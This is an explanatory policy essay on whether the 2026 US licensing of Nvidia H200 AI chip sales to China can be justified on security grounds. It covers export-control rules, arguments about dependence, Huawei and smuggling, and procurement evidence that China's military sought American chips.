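# Can selling advanced AI chips to a rival be justified if its military may use them?

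## What is being sold, and why does the buyer's military matter?

Since January 2026 the United States has licensed American companies to sell powerful AI chips to customers in China, on condition that China's military does not use them. The policy mainly covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips such as AMD's MI325X. Before that, the United States had refused for more than three years to let chips of this class go to China. A conditional sale is one that may go ahead only if the buyer, the seller or the buyer's government meets stated terms, and the most important term here is the ban on military use. Supporters and opponents of the policy both argue from national security, but they often mean different things by it.

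### What an AI chip does

An AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models. Training adjusts billions of stored numbers until a model's output improves, and running the model uses those numbers to compute an answer to a question. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an AI chip carries out thousands of these multiplications at once. Memory speed also matters, because the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives. US regulators rate arithmetic speed by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits (binary digits) in each operation. The H200 performs roughly 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

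The H200 is good by American standards but no longer the best. It belongs to a generation that Nvidia first released in 2022, and *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF, noted that Nvidia had already moved on to a faster generation, with another due in 2026. The H200 was still a large step up from what China could get at the time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* put its processing power at more than six times that of the best American chip then approved for China. The same analysis cited researchers at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, who found that the best chip from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, performed 60 percent as well as Nvidia's H100, a close relative of the H200.

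The number of chips matters as well as their quality, because large models are trained on thousands of chips wired together in data centres. Enough weaker chips can do the work of a smaller number of strong ones, though they use more electricity and lose more time passing data around. Chris McGuire, one of three experts in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China*, gave this as a reason why Washington had refused to sell even older chips. McGuire estimated that three million H200s in a year would at least triple the compute (the processing capacity that AI chips supply, whether owned or rented) that China could add domestically. The three million figure is an assumption based on the share of Nvidia's revenue that used to come from China. Still, the estimate shows why limiting the quality of each chip does little to limit the total capability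 sold.

An AI chip does the same multiplication whatever the purpose. The same chips can predict a shopper's next purchase or the next word in a sentence, and a weapons laboratory can use them to simulate an explosion or the airflow around a missile. The owner switches between these jobs by loading different software. CNAS (2023), a Washington defence think tank, wrote that the chips then under American controls would have benefited China's economy, weapons systems and surveillance apparatus. The trade term for such goods is "dual-use". A seller cannot make an AI chip safe by choosing a civilian model, so any safety has to come from knowing who uses the chip and for what.

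### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and decides on licences with other departments that review the applications. The outcome depends largely on which review policy applies. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse an application unless there is a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, they judge each application on its merits and may still refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and its equivalents from the presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but did not itself approve any sales. To qualify for case-by-case review, exporters must certify that they meet conditions on supply, security and the absence of military users.

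American law then has several ways of marking a buyer as military, and they do quite different things.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* defines a military end user as a country's armed services, its national guard and national police, most of its intelligence bodies, and any person or entity "whose actions or functions are intended to support" a military end use. Military end use means, roughly, building a product into a military item, or helping to develop, produce, operate or maintain one. The armed services count whatever they do with the chip, so a People's Liberation Army (PLA) office that wanted H200s for its payroll would still be a military end user. Private firms are harder to classify because BIS publishes a list of military end users but warns that it is incomplete, and exporters must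 work out whether an unlisted customer fits the definition. Applications to supply a Chinese military end user face a presumption of denial.

The Entity List names organisations that need a licence, usually refused, to receive controlled goods. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, decides who goes on it. An organisation need not be military to be listed. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that it could list companies whose own government keeps blocking American end-use checks, the visits or inquiries that confirm where goods are and how their owners use them. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions on certain listed organisations to their affiliates, then suspended that rule for a year. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension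 to January 10, 2027, so for now an unlisted subsidiary does not automatically share its parent's restrictions.

The Pentagon's Chinese Military Companies list sounds the most severe but restricts chip sales the least. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not buy from the firms on it. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains that a listing does not in itself forbid exports to them. BIS has, however, treated presence on an earlier Pentagon list as a "red flag" that calls for more checking. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 65 entities, including Alibaba and Baidu, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Both run large cloud businesses and train their own AI models, so they are the sort of customer that would want thousands of H200s. The Commerce Department can still license chip sales to a firm after the Pentagon has listed it.

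### Two routes to a military

The Pentagon's list is a response to military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. The Pentagon, in a statement quoted in Baker McKenzie's *US Government Updates 1260H List of Chinese Military Companies*, says the policy lets the PLA draw on "companies, universities, and research programs that appear to be civilian entities". If that is right, a seller can infer less from a buyer's civilian business than it could in most countries. Even so, not every Chinese technology company necessarily works for the PLA. The statute allows the Pentagon to list a firm as a contributor to military-civil fusion because it is affiliated with China's industry ministry, which is weak evidence about who uses the firm's computers.

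An army can get compute by acquiring chips directly, through a front company, or from a civilian buyer. It can also use remote access, which means renting time on chips in someone else's data centre. Renting involves no shipment or change of ownership. A forbidden user needs only an account, perhaps under another name, with a cloud provider in China that bought its H200s lawfully. The January 2026 rule therefore requires Chinese buyers to have know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for identifying their own customers and refusing forbidden ones.

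Chinese companies can also rent chips in data centres abroad, which the controls on shipping chips to China largely did not cover for years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced a rule to make the controls on remote access consistent with those on shipments. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total. About 760 H200s provide that much, while a large training run needs thousands.

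### From ban to conditional sale

The policy changed direction several times in a little over three years.

- On October 7, 2022 BIS announced the first broad controls on advanced AI chips for China.
- Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip that stayed within the American limits, for the Chinese market.
- In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 as well.
- In July 2025 it let H20 sales resume, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from such chips in China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) gives an account of the arrangement.
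- On December 8, 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to "approved customers" in China, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the government, as the Atlantic Council's *Why exporting advanced chips to China endangers US AI leadership* recorded. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had reportedly pressed the White House to loosen the restrictions. (Huang resigned in November 2026, as PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reported.)
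- On January 15, 2026 the BIS rule that put the December decision into law took effect.

The government collects its 25 percent through an import tariff. Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, and the chips are made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring them into the country before sending them to China. Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) describes the 25 percent tariff, which took effect on the same day as the rule. The tariff's technical limits fit the H200 and the MI325X, and it exempts nearly every domestic use, so in practice it applies to chips bound for China.

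### Two meanings of "national security"

A government can use the phrase to mean keeping a rival's armed forces weaker than they would otherwise be. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) justified the controls on the grounds that China uses advanced computing to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, speed up military planning and logistics, improve autonomous weapons and commit human rights abuses. On this reading, China's military is the whole problem, or nearly so, and a chip that truly stays in a shopping site's data centre does little harm.

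The phrase can also mean keeping one's own technological and economic lead. Three weeks before the controls, Sullivan (2022) argued in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* that the United States had been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) treated the October rules as the policy Sullivan had previewed, so both aims were there from the start.

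The 2026 rule, which loosened the controls, also cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority". In the press release, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The two administrations used the same aim to justify first a ban and then a sale, but they disagreed about what a technological lead consists of. Sullivan saw it as a gap in capability, which every good chip sold to China narrows, while defenders of the sales think it has more to do with how much of the world builds on American products.

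Some critics conclude that the security language mostly disguises an economic contest. Wilkins (2026), in *Wait, Why Exactly Is It So Bad to Sell AI Chips to China?*, argues that Washington is protecting its own economic order from a Chinese-led competitor. The article quotes a 2025 congressional report that describes American policy as sustaining US leadership while "slowing China's development of competitive capabilities". It also quotes Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democrats' leader, who called denying China the best chips the "best tool we have to outcompete China". These quotations show that the economic aim is real and that officials state it openly, but not that the military worry is a pretext, since BIS spelled that worry out in 2022. Chatham House makes a narrower complaint that is harder to answer. It says that the 15 percent deal muddled security, economic and trade objectives, and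 that if a chip is too dangerous to sell, a levy does nothing to reduce the risk.

The two aims overlap. Jessica Brandt, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, described races to build the best models, to bring AI into military and intelligence systems, and to spread it through the economy, with economic success feeding back into national power. But a ban on military use, and anything China's government might disclose to support it, would mainly address concerns about the PLA. If Beijing could prove that no soldier would ever use an H200, someone who cared only about the PLA would lose most of their objection, but the proof would do little to protect the lead, because Chinese laboratories would still catch up and Chinese cloud companies would still compete abroad.

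### What would count as a justification

A conditional sale is justified on security grounds if it leaves the selling country safer than the realistic alternatives would. "Safer" mainly means safer from the military forces and intelligence services the country may have to face. A technological lead or revenue counts to the extent that it adds to the country's military or intelligence strength. Money that only improves Nvidia's or the Treasury's finances is a reason to sell, but not a security reason.

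A sale has to be compared with alternatives that exist. If the United States refused to sell, China would still have Huawei's chips, the American chips it already owns, and whatever it could rent or smuggle. Renting is another alternative, and Brandt preferred it to selling. The provider can cut a tenant off and renegotiate at every renewal, and a tenant finds it harder to pass access on unnoticed. Since November 2026, large-scale renting to Chinese companies from new data-centre capacity has needed American permission, so Washington can set terms there too. The United States could also sell on other terms, with fewer chips, weaker ones, different buyers or more disclosure from Beijing. A sale might be better than a flat refusal and still fail the test if renting would have brought the same benefit and kept the power to switch the chips off.

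## What is the security case for selling?

The security case for selling depends on what China would do if it could not buy. Jensen Huang made this case while he was Nvidia's chief executive, a job he held until November 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, as head of BIS, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, have also made it, and ITIF set out the fullest written version in December 2025. Between them, they argue that a ban drives Chinese companies to Huawei, gives Chinese chipmakers money and practice, and reduces American influence over a large part of the world's AI industry. They also argue that the H200 is old enough to sell, and that Washington can monitor legal sales more easily than smuggling.

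### Dependence on American chips

Developers seldom write software for an AI chip from scratch. On Nvidia's chips they use CUDA, the company's programming platform, which comes with large libraries of ready-made code and directly supports the most popular tools for building AI models. Huawei's chips need a different platform, CANN, which works most directly with Huawei's own model-building tool. Switching platforms can cause costly delays, and ITIF argues that developers who switch to Huawei's may not want to switch back. It wants Washington to use strong Chinese demand for H200s to keep Chinese developers on American products while it still can.

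This dependence helps national security only if Washington can use it, most obviously by threatening to cut off supply. Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* explains why that threat is weaker than it sounds by comparing AI chips to generators. An electricity company can cut off a customer, but a generator's maker has no control over a machine that is already running. H200s in a Chinese data centre would likewise keep working after an American cut-off. Washington could withhold only future shipments, which would restore the old ban but leave China with more chips than before.

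The same article gives reasons to doubt that CUDA ties its users closely to Nvidia. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both relied on Nvidia's chips early on, and both have since moved most of their work to chips from Amazon or Google. They had no political reason to switch, whereas Beijing is pressing Chinese companies to do so. The comparison slightly overstates how easily Chinese companies could switch, because the American laboratories had excellent chips to move to and a Chinese laboratory would be moving to worse ones. But Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) notes that the Chinese company Zhipu built GLM-5, a capable coding model, entirely on domestic chips.

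Nvidia's history in China weakens the dependence argument. Huang said the company had about 95 percent of the market before the export controls, in an interview quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Beijing was already spending heavily to replace American suppliers. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that China had spent an estimated $145 billion on chip subsidies since 2014 and set aside nearly $70 billion more in December 2025. His testimony, published by the Washington think tank FDD as *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (2026), also quotes Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, who said in January that the purpose of importing chips was "to catch up better". Beijing did not settle for American chips when Nvidia had 95 percent of the market, so it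 probably won't if Nvidia has a smaller share.

Chinese developers do still depend on Nvidia to some extent. In *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, Li (2026) reported in July that Chinese chips had passed half of the home market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of the most advanced models. Nvidia's dominance had by then lasted through almost four years of export controls, so it does not seem to require unrestricted sales of its better chips.

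### Huawei's customers and Chinese self-sufficiency

Supporters of the sales also hope to hurt Huawei. When a Chinese company buys from Nvidia instead, Huawei loses revenue, fault reports and help improving its software. In *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins (2025) says the Trump team aims to deprive Chinese chipmakers of this revenue and feedback. A ban, by contrast, gives them a protected market. ITIF concludes that the American ban had been giving Beijing exactly what it wanted, because in September 2025, soon after Washington let sales of the weaker H20 resume, Beijing told its companies not to buy from Nvidia.

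Shipments in 2026 fit this account at first sight. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Nvidia had 34 percent of the market and Huawei 28 percent, followed by Alibaba's chip business T-Head with 7 percent, Cambricon with 5, Kunlunxin with 4 and Hygon with 3. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more than a year earlier. By these figures, Nvidia's shipments fell by about 530,000 chips, and Huawei's rose by roughly half that. In the autumn, Huawei's Eric Xu said that its Ascend AI chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian-language report.

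In June 2025, Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, as Zafar reported in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. IDC counted more than 300,000 shipped in the first six months alone. Some of those may have come from stock, and the two counts may differ in what they include, but the official forecast still looks much too low.

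The figures reveal little about how licensed H200 sales would affect Huawei, because there were hardly any. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported that Nvidia had sold none to China by late February 2026, six weeks after the licensing rule took effect. By May the Commerce Department had cleared around 10 Chinese companies to buy them. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that Kessler still spoke of "minimal exports" in testimony on July 14. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported limited deliveries in August, with Beijing keeping most of each company's allowance out of the mainland. Huawei therefore grew first under an American ban and then under a licensing rule that led to almost no sales. It is also unclear what Nvidia was shipping in the meantime, because IDC did not say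 which products made up Nvidia's 34 percent share, or whether they included the newer B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese account of the same data.

H200 sales in China can take revenue from Huawei only if Huawei has chips it cannot sell. Most of the evidence suggests that it sells everything it can make, so the H200s go to companies that would otherwise have done without. Pottinger's testimony quotes Yao Shunyu, chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Tencent, as saying in January that "the main bottleneck is production capacity". Phillips-Robins expected Beijing to make companies keep using Huawei's products and to let foreign chips make up whatever Chinese makers could not supply. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) calls the purchases a reversible measure that gives China time to build its own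 industry.

ITIF's argument is stronger over the long term. A protected market helps Huawei finance its next factories, and engineers who must use CANN will gradually improve it. But Beijing can protect that market whatever Washington does, as it did in September 2025. Feith (2026), a former White House technology official, adds in Senate testimony titled *AI and the American Dream* that China came to dominate batteries, solar panels and electric vehicles without comparable American controls to spur it on. Feith concludes that looser controls would not prevent Chinese self-sufficiency but "would subsidize it".

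If factory capacity limits Huawei's output, access to chipmaking equipment affects that output more than H200 sales do. Phillips-Robins thinks a plan to take Huawei's customers would work best alongside tighter controls on this equipment, but warns that the Dutch government may be reluctant to add such controls while Washington itself sells AI chips. ITIF leaves out this security risk of selling.

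Counting chips also makes Huawei look stronger than it is. Feith says that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best. By that measure, Huawei's 572,000 chips were equivalent to roughly 70,000 to 115,000 of Nvidia's leading ones, and a second half-year like the first would bring the 2026 total to between 140,000 and 230,000. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank whose forecast Feith cites, expected the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei this year and about 6.9 million from the United States. Huawei may well be beating that forecast, but its output would still be only 2 or 3 percent of the forecast American total, even assuming that every chip it shipped was its best model. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, expects the best American chip to go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's best to seventeen times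 by 2027, according to Pottinger's testimony. A ban may therefore have given Huawei more customers without helping it catch up with Nvidia.

### Paying for American research

Revenue from Chinese sales could also pay for the next generation of American chips. ITIF emphasizes this benefit and opposes the government's 25 percent levy because it leaves Nvidia less to reinvest. Huang has complained that the controls forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion Chinese market to Huawei.

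Nvidia's research probably does not depend on sales to China. On November 17, 2026, the company reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, up 103 percent from a year earlier. It forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre AI chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If Nvidia captured all of a $50 billion Chinese market every year, that would add about 11 percent to its current sales, before the levy. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the reported quarter and forecast total operating expenses of about $11 billion, including research, for the next one.

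A company with that much cash to give back has other ways to fund its engineers. The argument would be more convincing for a weaker chipmaker, or if the AI boom ended and American customers stopped buying.

### Selling the older chips

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler justifies licensing the H200 by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". On this view, the best chips pose the danger, and a chip that was too advanced to sell in 2023 may be safe to sell once Nvidia has replaced it. The United States would keep its lead as long as it held back the newest generation.

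Phillips-Robins replies that how many chips are sold matters far more than which model they are. At the end of 2025, most of the world's largest AI clusters still ran on the H200 or its predecessor, and Huawei did not expect to match the H200 until late 2027. The Institute for Progress estimated that China would buy more than two million H200s a year if nothing stopped it, enough to cut the American lead in installed compute from over tenfold to between 1.2 and 5 times. Phillips-Robins thinks the United States would probably keep a large advantage if China bought only a couple of hundred thousand. The argument for selling older chips is therefore reasonable only when the sales are small.

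ITIF also argues that China does not need H200s to compete. It says that China has about a quarter of the world's data-centre computing capacity, some of it idle, and that electricity is a tighter limit than chips. But Feith cites leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek who have called their limited access to advanced chips the main constraint on their plans, and ITIF itself reports strong Chinese demand for the H200. Both accounts could be true if the idle capacity consists mostly of weak chips, but in that case China is short of strong chips like the H200.

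Selling older chips also has no clear stopping point. The Trump administration has said that Blackwell chips should not go to China. But Nvidia had begun shipping their successor, Vera Rubin, by November 2026, so Blackwells are now an older model too, and Kessler's principle gives no obvious reason to keep withholding them for long.

The age of a chip has little to do with its military value. A weapons laboratory gains from an H200 if the chip is better than what it already has, or if it can get more of them. The gain is just as large when an American laboratory has something newer. Holding back the newest generation therefore protects a technological lead but does much less to limit what the PLA can do.

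### Watching a legal trade

China has been getting American chips without permission for years. Feith cites an independent estimate that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s by the end of 2025, with a middle figure of about 660,000, or a third of China's compute. Licensed exporters, unlike smugglers, tell BIS who their customers are and how many chips they are selling. Kessler told Congress in July that BIS had screened the H200 buyers, refused some orders and made buyers accept inspections.

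Phillips-Robins expected that if legal sales stayed in the low hundreds of thousands of chips, many of those chips would replace ones that Chinese developers would otherwise have smuggled or used remotely. China's total compute would then rise by much less than the computing power of the chips sold.

This depends on buyers giving up their other sources, and many have little reason to. A smuggled Blackwell is a better chip than an H200 bought under licence, and Feith suspects that some Chinese companies have shown little interest in H200s because they already get better chips through smuggling, remote access or purchases abroad. Too few H200s had reached China by July to have displaced much of that supply.

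Inspections also require enough staff. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the same congressional committee that enforcement staff were "spread too thin", with more cases and leads than they could handle. BIS had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and was asking for money to raise that to 65. The agency has to both chase smugglers and check licensed buyers, so each new sale adds to the work of staff who are already behind. Phillips-Robins also expects the US government to struggle to stop chips from changing hands inside China. A licence usefully records where an H200 went first, but an official would have to go back later to learn whether it was still there and who was using it.

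### How soon superintelligence might arrive

This disagreement is partly about timing. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that surpasses people in every field. Segal writes in *The AI Balance of Power* that it could arrive in three to five years if models keep improving predictably as developers add computing power and data. In that case, a modest lead in computing power now might have large consequences.

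In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) base the choice of policy on three questions: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or will level off, whether a country that falls behind can easily catch up, and whether China is really racing for the most advanced AI. The answers combine into eight possible worlds. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing, they would tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability". If China could catch up because it had built a workable chip supply of its own, they think chip controls would be essentially useless.

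In February 2026, Brookings used the argument to support selling. It held that AI progress had reached a plateau, with only modest gains, and that leading models had become hard to tell apart. It argued that without superintelligence in sight, strict controls would mostly shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market. Sullivan and Feldman do not go nearly so far, since they treat compute as the foundation of AI power in most of their worlds, including some where progress levels off.

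The plateau in AI progress did not last. During 2026, AI systems solved famous open problems in mathematics and became able to finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Feith called Anthropic's Mythos model a warning of how powerful AI-enabled hacking may become. Stalled progress is therefore no longer a good reason to loosen the export controls, although none of this proves that superintelligence is near.

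If superintelligence is near and hard to copy, selling H200s looks worse at the end of 2026 than it did at the start. The answer is less clear if copying is easy, which it may be, since the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones. China could be keeping up by training its models on the answers of American ones, by theft, or by clever engineering on fewer chips. Sullivan and Feldman think chip controls would still delay China in that case. They would call the controls useless if China kept up mainly because it had plenty of its own chips, but Huawei's small output makes that unlikely.

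If progress slows, the Brookings case becomes stronger again, but mainly for people who worry about the technological lead, because the military uses that BIS listed in 2022, such as weapons design and logistics, do not need superintelligence.

Timing also affects the strength of the arguments about dependence and Huawei. The benefits build up over many years as Huawei misses out on customers and experience, while China can use an H200 soon after delivery. A government that thinks the next three years will be decisive should care most about how much compute China has now. One that expects a contest of decades has more reason to consider who will make China's chips in 2035.

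### If the PLA can get the chips

Huang has said that the PLA does not need Nvidia's chips, but the case for selling should not rely on that. If Washington cannot keep the military from using H200s in China, the arguments about dependence and Huawei could still be right, but the gains would have to outweigh whatever the PLA got from the chips. That looks unlikely while Beijing reserves much of the market for its own companies and lets in American chips to cover shortages. The argument that sales fund research adds little, given Nvidia's strong finances.

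The argument for selling older chips fails for now, because the H200 is useful to the PLA, which cannot get enough chips as good from Huawei. The argument could become stronger if Huawei matches the H200 in late 2027, as it predicts, and can make its chip in large numbers, because an American sale would then add less to what the PLA could buy at home. By this reasoning, the time to sell a chip is when China can make enough equivalent chips, which may be well after Nvidia has released a successor.

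Washington would still know from licences how many H200s had legally entered China, and so how many the PLA could have obtained from that source. This would help American planners but would not weaken the PLA.

The strongest argument is that legal chips replace smuggled ones. If a Chinese company buys a licensed H200 instead of an equivalent smuggled chip, the PLA has access to no more compute than before, even if it can use every chip in the country. But this argument holds only for small sales, and only if smuggling falls by about as much as legal sales rise. Washington would have trouble showing that smuggling had fallen that much, since the high end of the smuggling estimate Feith cites is more than five times the low end.

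## Does China's military get and use American AI chips?

Nvidia's Jensen Huang gave the best-known answer in July 2025, when the interviewer on CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2025) asked whether sales to China would also help its military and intelligence services build better weapons. Huang replied that nobody had to worry about that, because China's military would not build on American technology when Washington could limit the supply at any time. He added that China already had plenty of computing capacity, so its armed forces "don't need Nvidia's chips".

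If the PLA avoids American chips on principle, it should not request them by name in its purchasing notices. Public records are a fairly good test of this. If it simply has enough Chinese chips, it might still buy some American ones for convenience, but it could manage without them. Whether it could depends on how many chips its work takes, and no public source gives that number.

### What the PLA wants AI for

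The PLA publishes requests for bids for much of what it wants. Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) describes requests for software to help commanders pick targets, find ships and submarines, jam satellite signals, defend and probe computer networks, and make deepfakes. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles, and others were for forecasts of political events from news reports and social media. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were small and many deadlines were only three to six months away, which suggests that the PLA is still experimenting.

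These jobs need very different amounts of compute. Bresnick (2026) says in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* that advanced chips matter for combining data from many sensors, for language models and for decision-support software, but that several uses of AI, especially in image recognition, do not need them. A drone that recognises trucks, for example, carries a small processor because a server would be too heavy.

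Training a language model takes far more compute than using it. The Chinese company DataExa offers a military model called Tianji that answers questions, plans missions and compiles intelligence. According to *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, by chinatechnosphere, a version with 130 billion parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts) appears to run on about six of Huawei's Ascend chips. A single headquarters could therefore have its own copy, but serving thousands of officers at once would take many more chips.

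Simulation can use almost any amount of compute, because engineers can always model the airflow or the blast in finer detail, but actual requests may be modest. In July 2024 a PLA unit sought 10 million core-hours (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour) on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia's V100 or A100 chips. About 1,140 cores running for a year would provide that much computing time, and a few dozen ordinary servers have that many cores.

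### What purchasing records can show

Most of the evidence about chips comes from military procurement notices. A unit publishes a request listing what it wants, then an award notice naming the winning supplier and the price. There is seldom public evidence that the chips were delivered or used, and there is none for classified purchases.

CSET's *Silicon Twist* (2022), the earliest large study, searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020, before the broad American chip controls. It found 24 contracts for a total of 97 AI chips. American companies had designed nearly all of these chips, and the study found no orders for high-end Chinese ones. CSET also warned that the PLA often buys finished AI systems from universities and private companies that themselves buy American chips, and a count of chip orders misses these purchases.

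WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) covers more years and more buyers. The company, which sells data on Chinese businesses, examined more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 list specific chip models. Nvidia's A100, which Washington barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records. The A800, which Nvidia made to comply with those first controls, appears in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17. The buyers included the Rocket Force, the Air Force and the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare.

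Huang's first prediction was therefore wrong. PLA units have requested Nvidia chips by name for years, both before and after the export controls. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. A commission that advises Congress on China also found in its November 2026 annual report that the PLA was seeking advanced Nvidia chips because Chinese ones still lagged, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026).

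Huang was right about the trend, though. McFaul and Bresnick note that many of the PLA's requests now require domestic technology. Reuters reporters, in a story carried by BusinessWorld, found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei's chips, whereas CSET had found no such orders in the records from 2020. Some parts of the PLA evidently worry about relying on American suppliers, while others choose chips by how well they work.

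It is harder to establish that the chips arrived. In The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026), John Costello, who wrote the WireScreen report, says the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping China's military. The article also notes that the records show suppliers agreeing to deliver, but not the deliveries themselves. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* gives the same caveat. Costello's "irrefutably" is too strong for documents of this kind.

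Still, it is unlikely that most of the orders failed, because military buyers kept placing them for six years and would have had little reason to if the chips never came. Failed orders also left evidence. Costello said that the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a research institute of the Cyberspace Force, had to readvertise some bids for American chips after the 2022 and 2023 controls, and that the military took about a year to adapt.

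US sanctions also lend some support to the evidence from procurement records. The Wire China reports that Sitonholy, a company in Tianjin, won a Cyberspace Force contract for data-processing accelerators in 2022, when it was one of Nvidia's top-tier partners. The records do not show whether it delivered, but in 2024 the US Commerce Department sanctioned it for acquiring American-origin goods to support the PLA's modernisation. Nvidia told The Wire China that it had done no business with Sitonholy for several years.

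### A blacklisted university and two H200s

The clearest recent case comes from *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters review of 26 Chinese procurement and corporate records from 2026. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does research on military aircraft, missiles and satellites, has been on the US Entity List since 2001. In October 2026 it published a record of buying two H200s for its management school from a Chinese supplier for 874,700 yuan ($123,000).

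The university rented at least 56 chips and bought two. In January its cybersecurity school signed two seven-month contracts, each for access to servers with eight H200s. Each contract cost about 441,000 yuan, roughly the price of buying one H200. The university also rented servers with eight A100s and eight A800s, and in April one of its institutes ordered computing services that called for at least 24 A100s.

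These contracts are limited evidence about the conditional sale. Nvidia had sold no H200s to China under the new policy by late February, so the ones the university rented in January could not have come from licensed sales. They had either entered China without permission or were in a data centre abroad, and the records give little indication of which. The two chips from October may have come from licensed sales, because a limited number of licensed H200s had reached China by then. EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that the record confirms neither their origin nor their delivery. But Chinese law requires a public buyer to check that a supplier can fulfil an order before announcing the winner, which makes delivery more likely.

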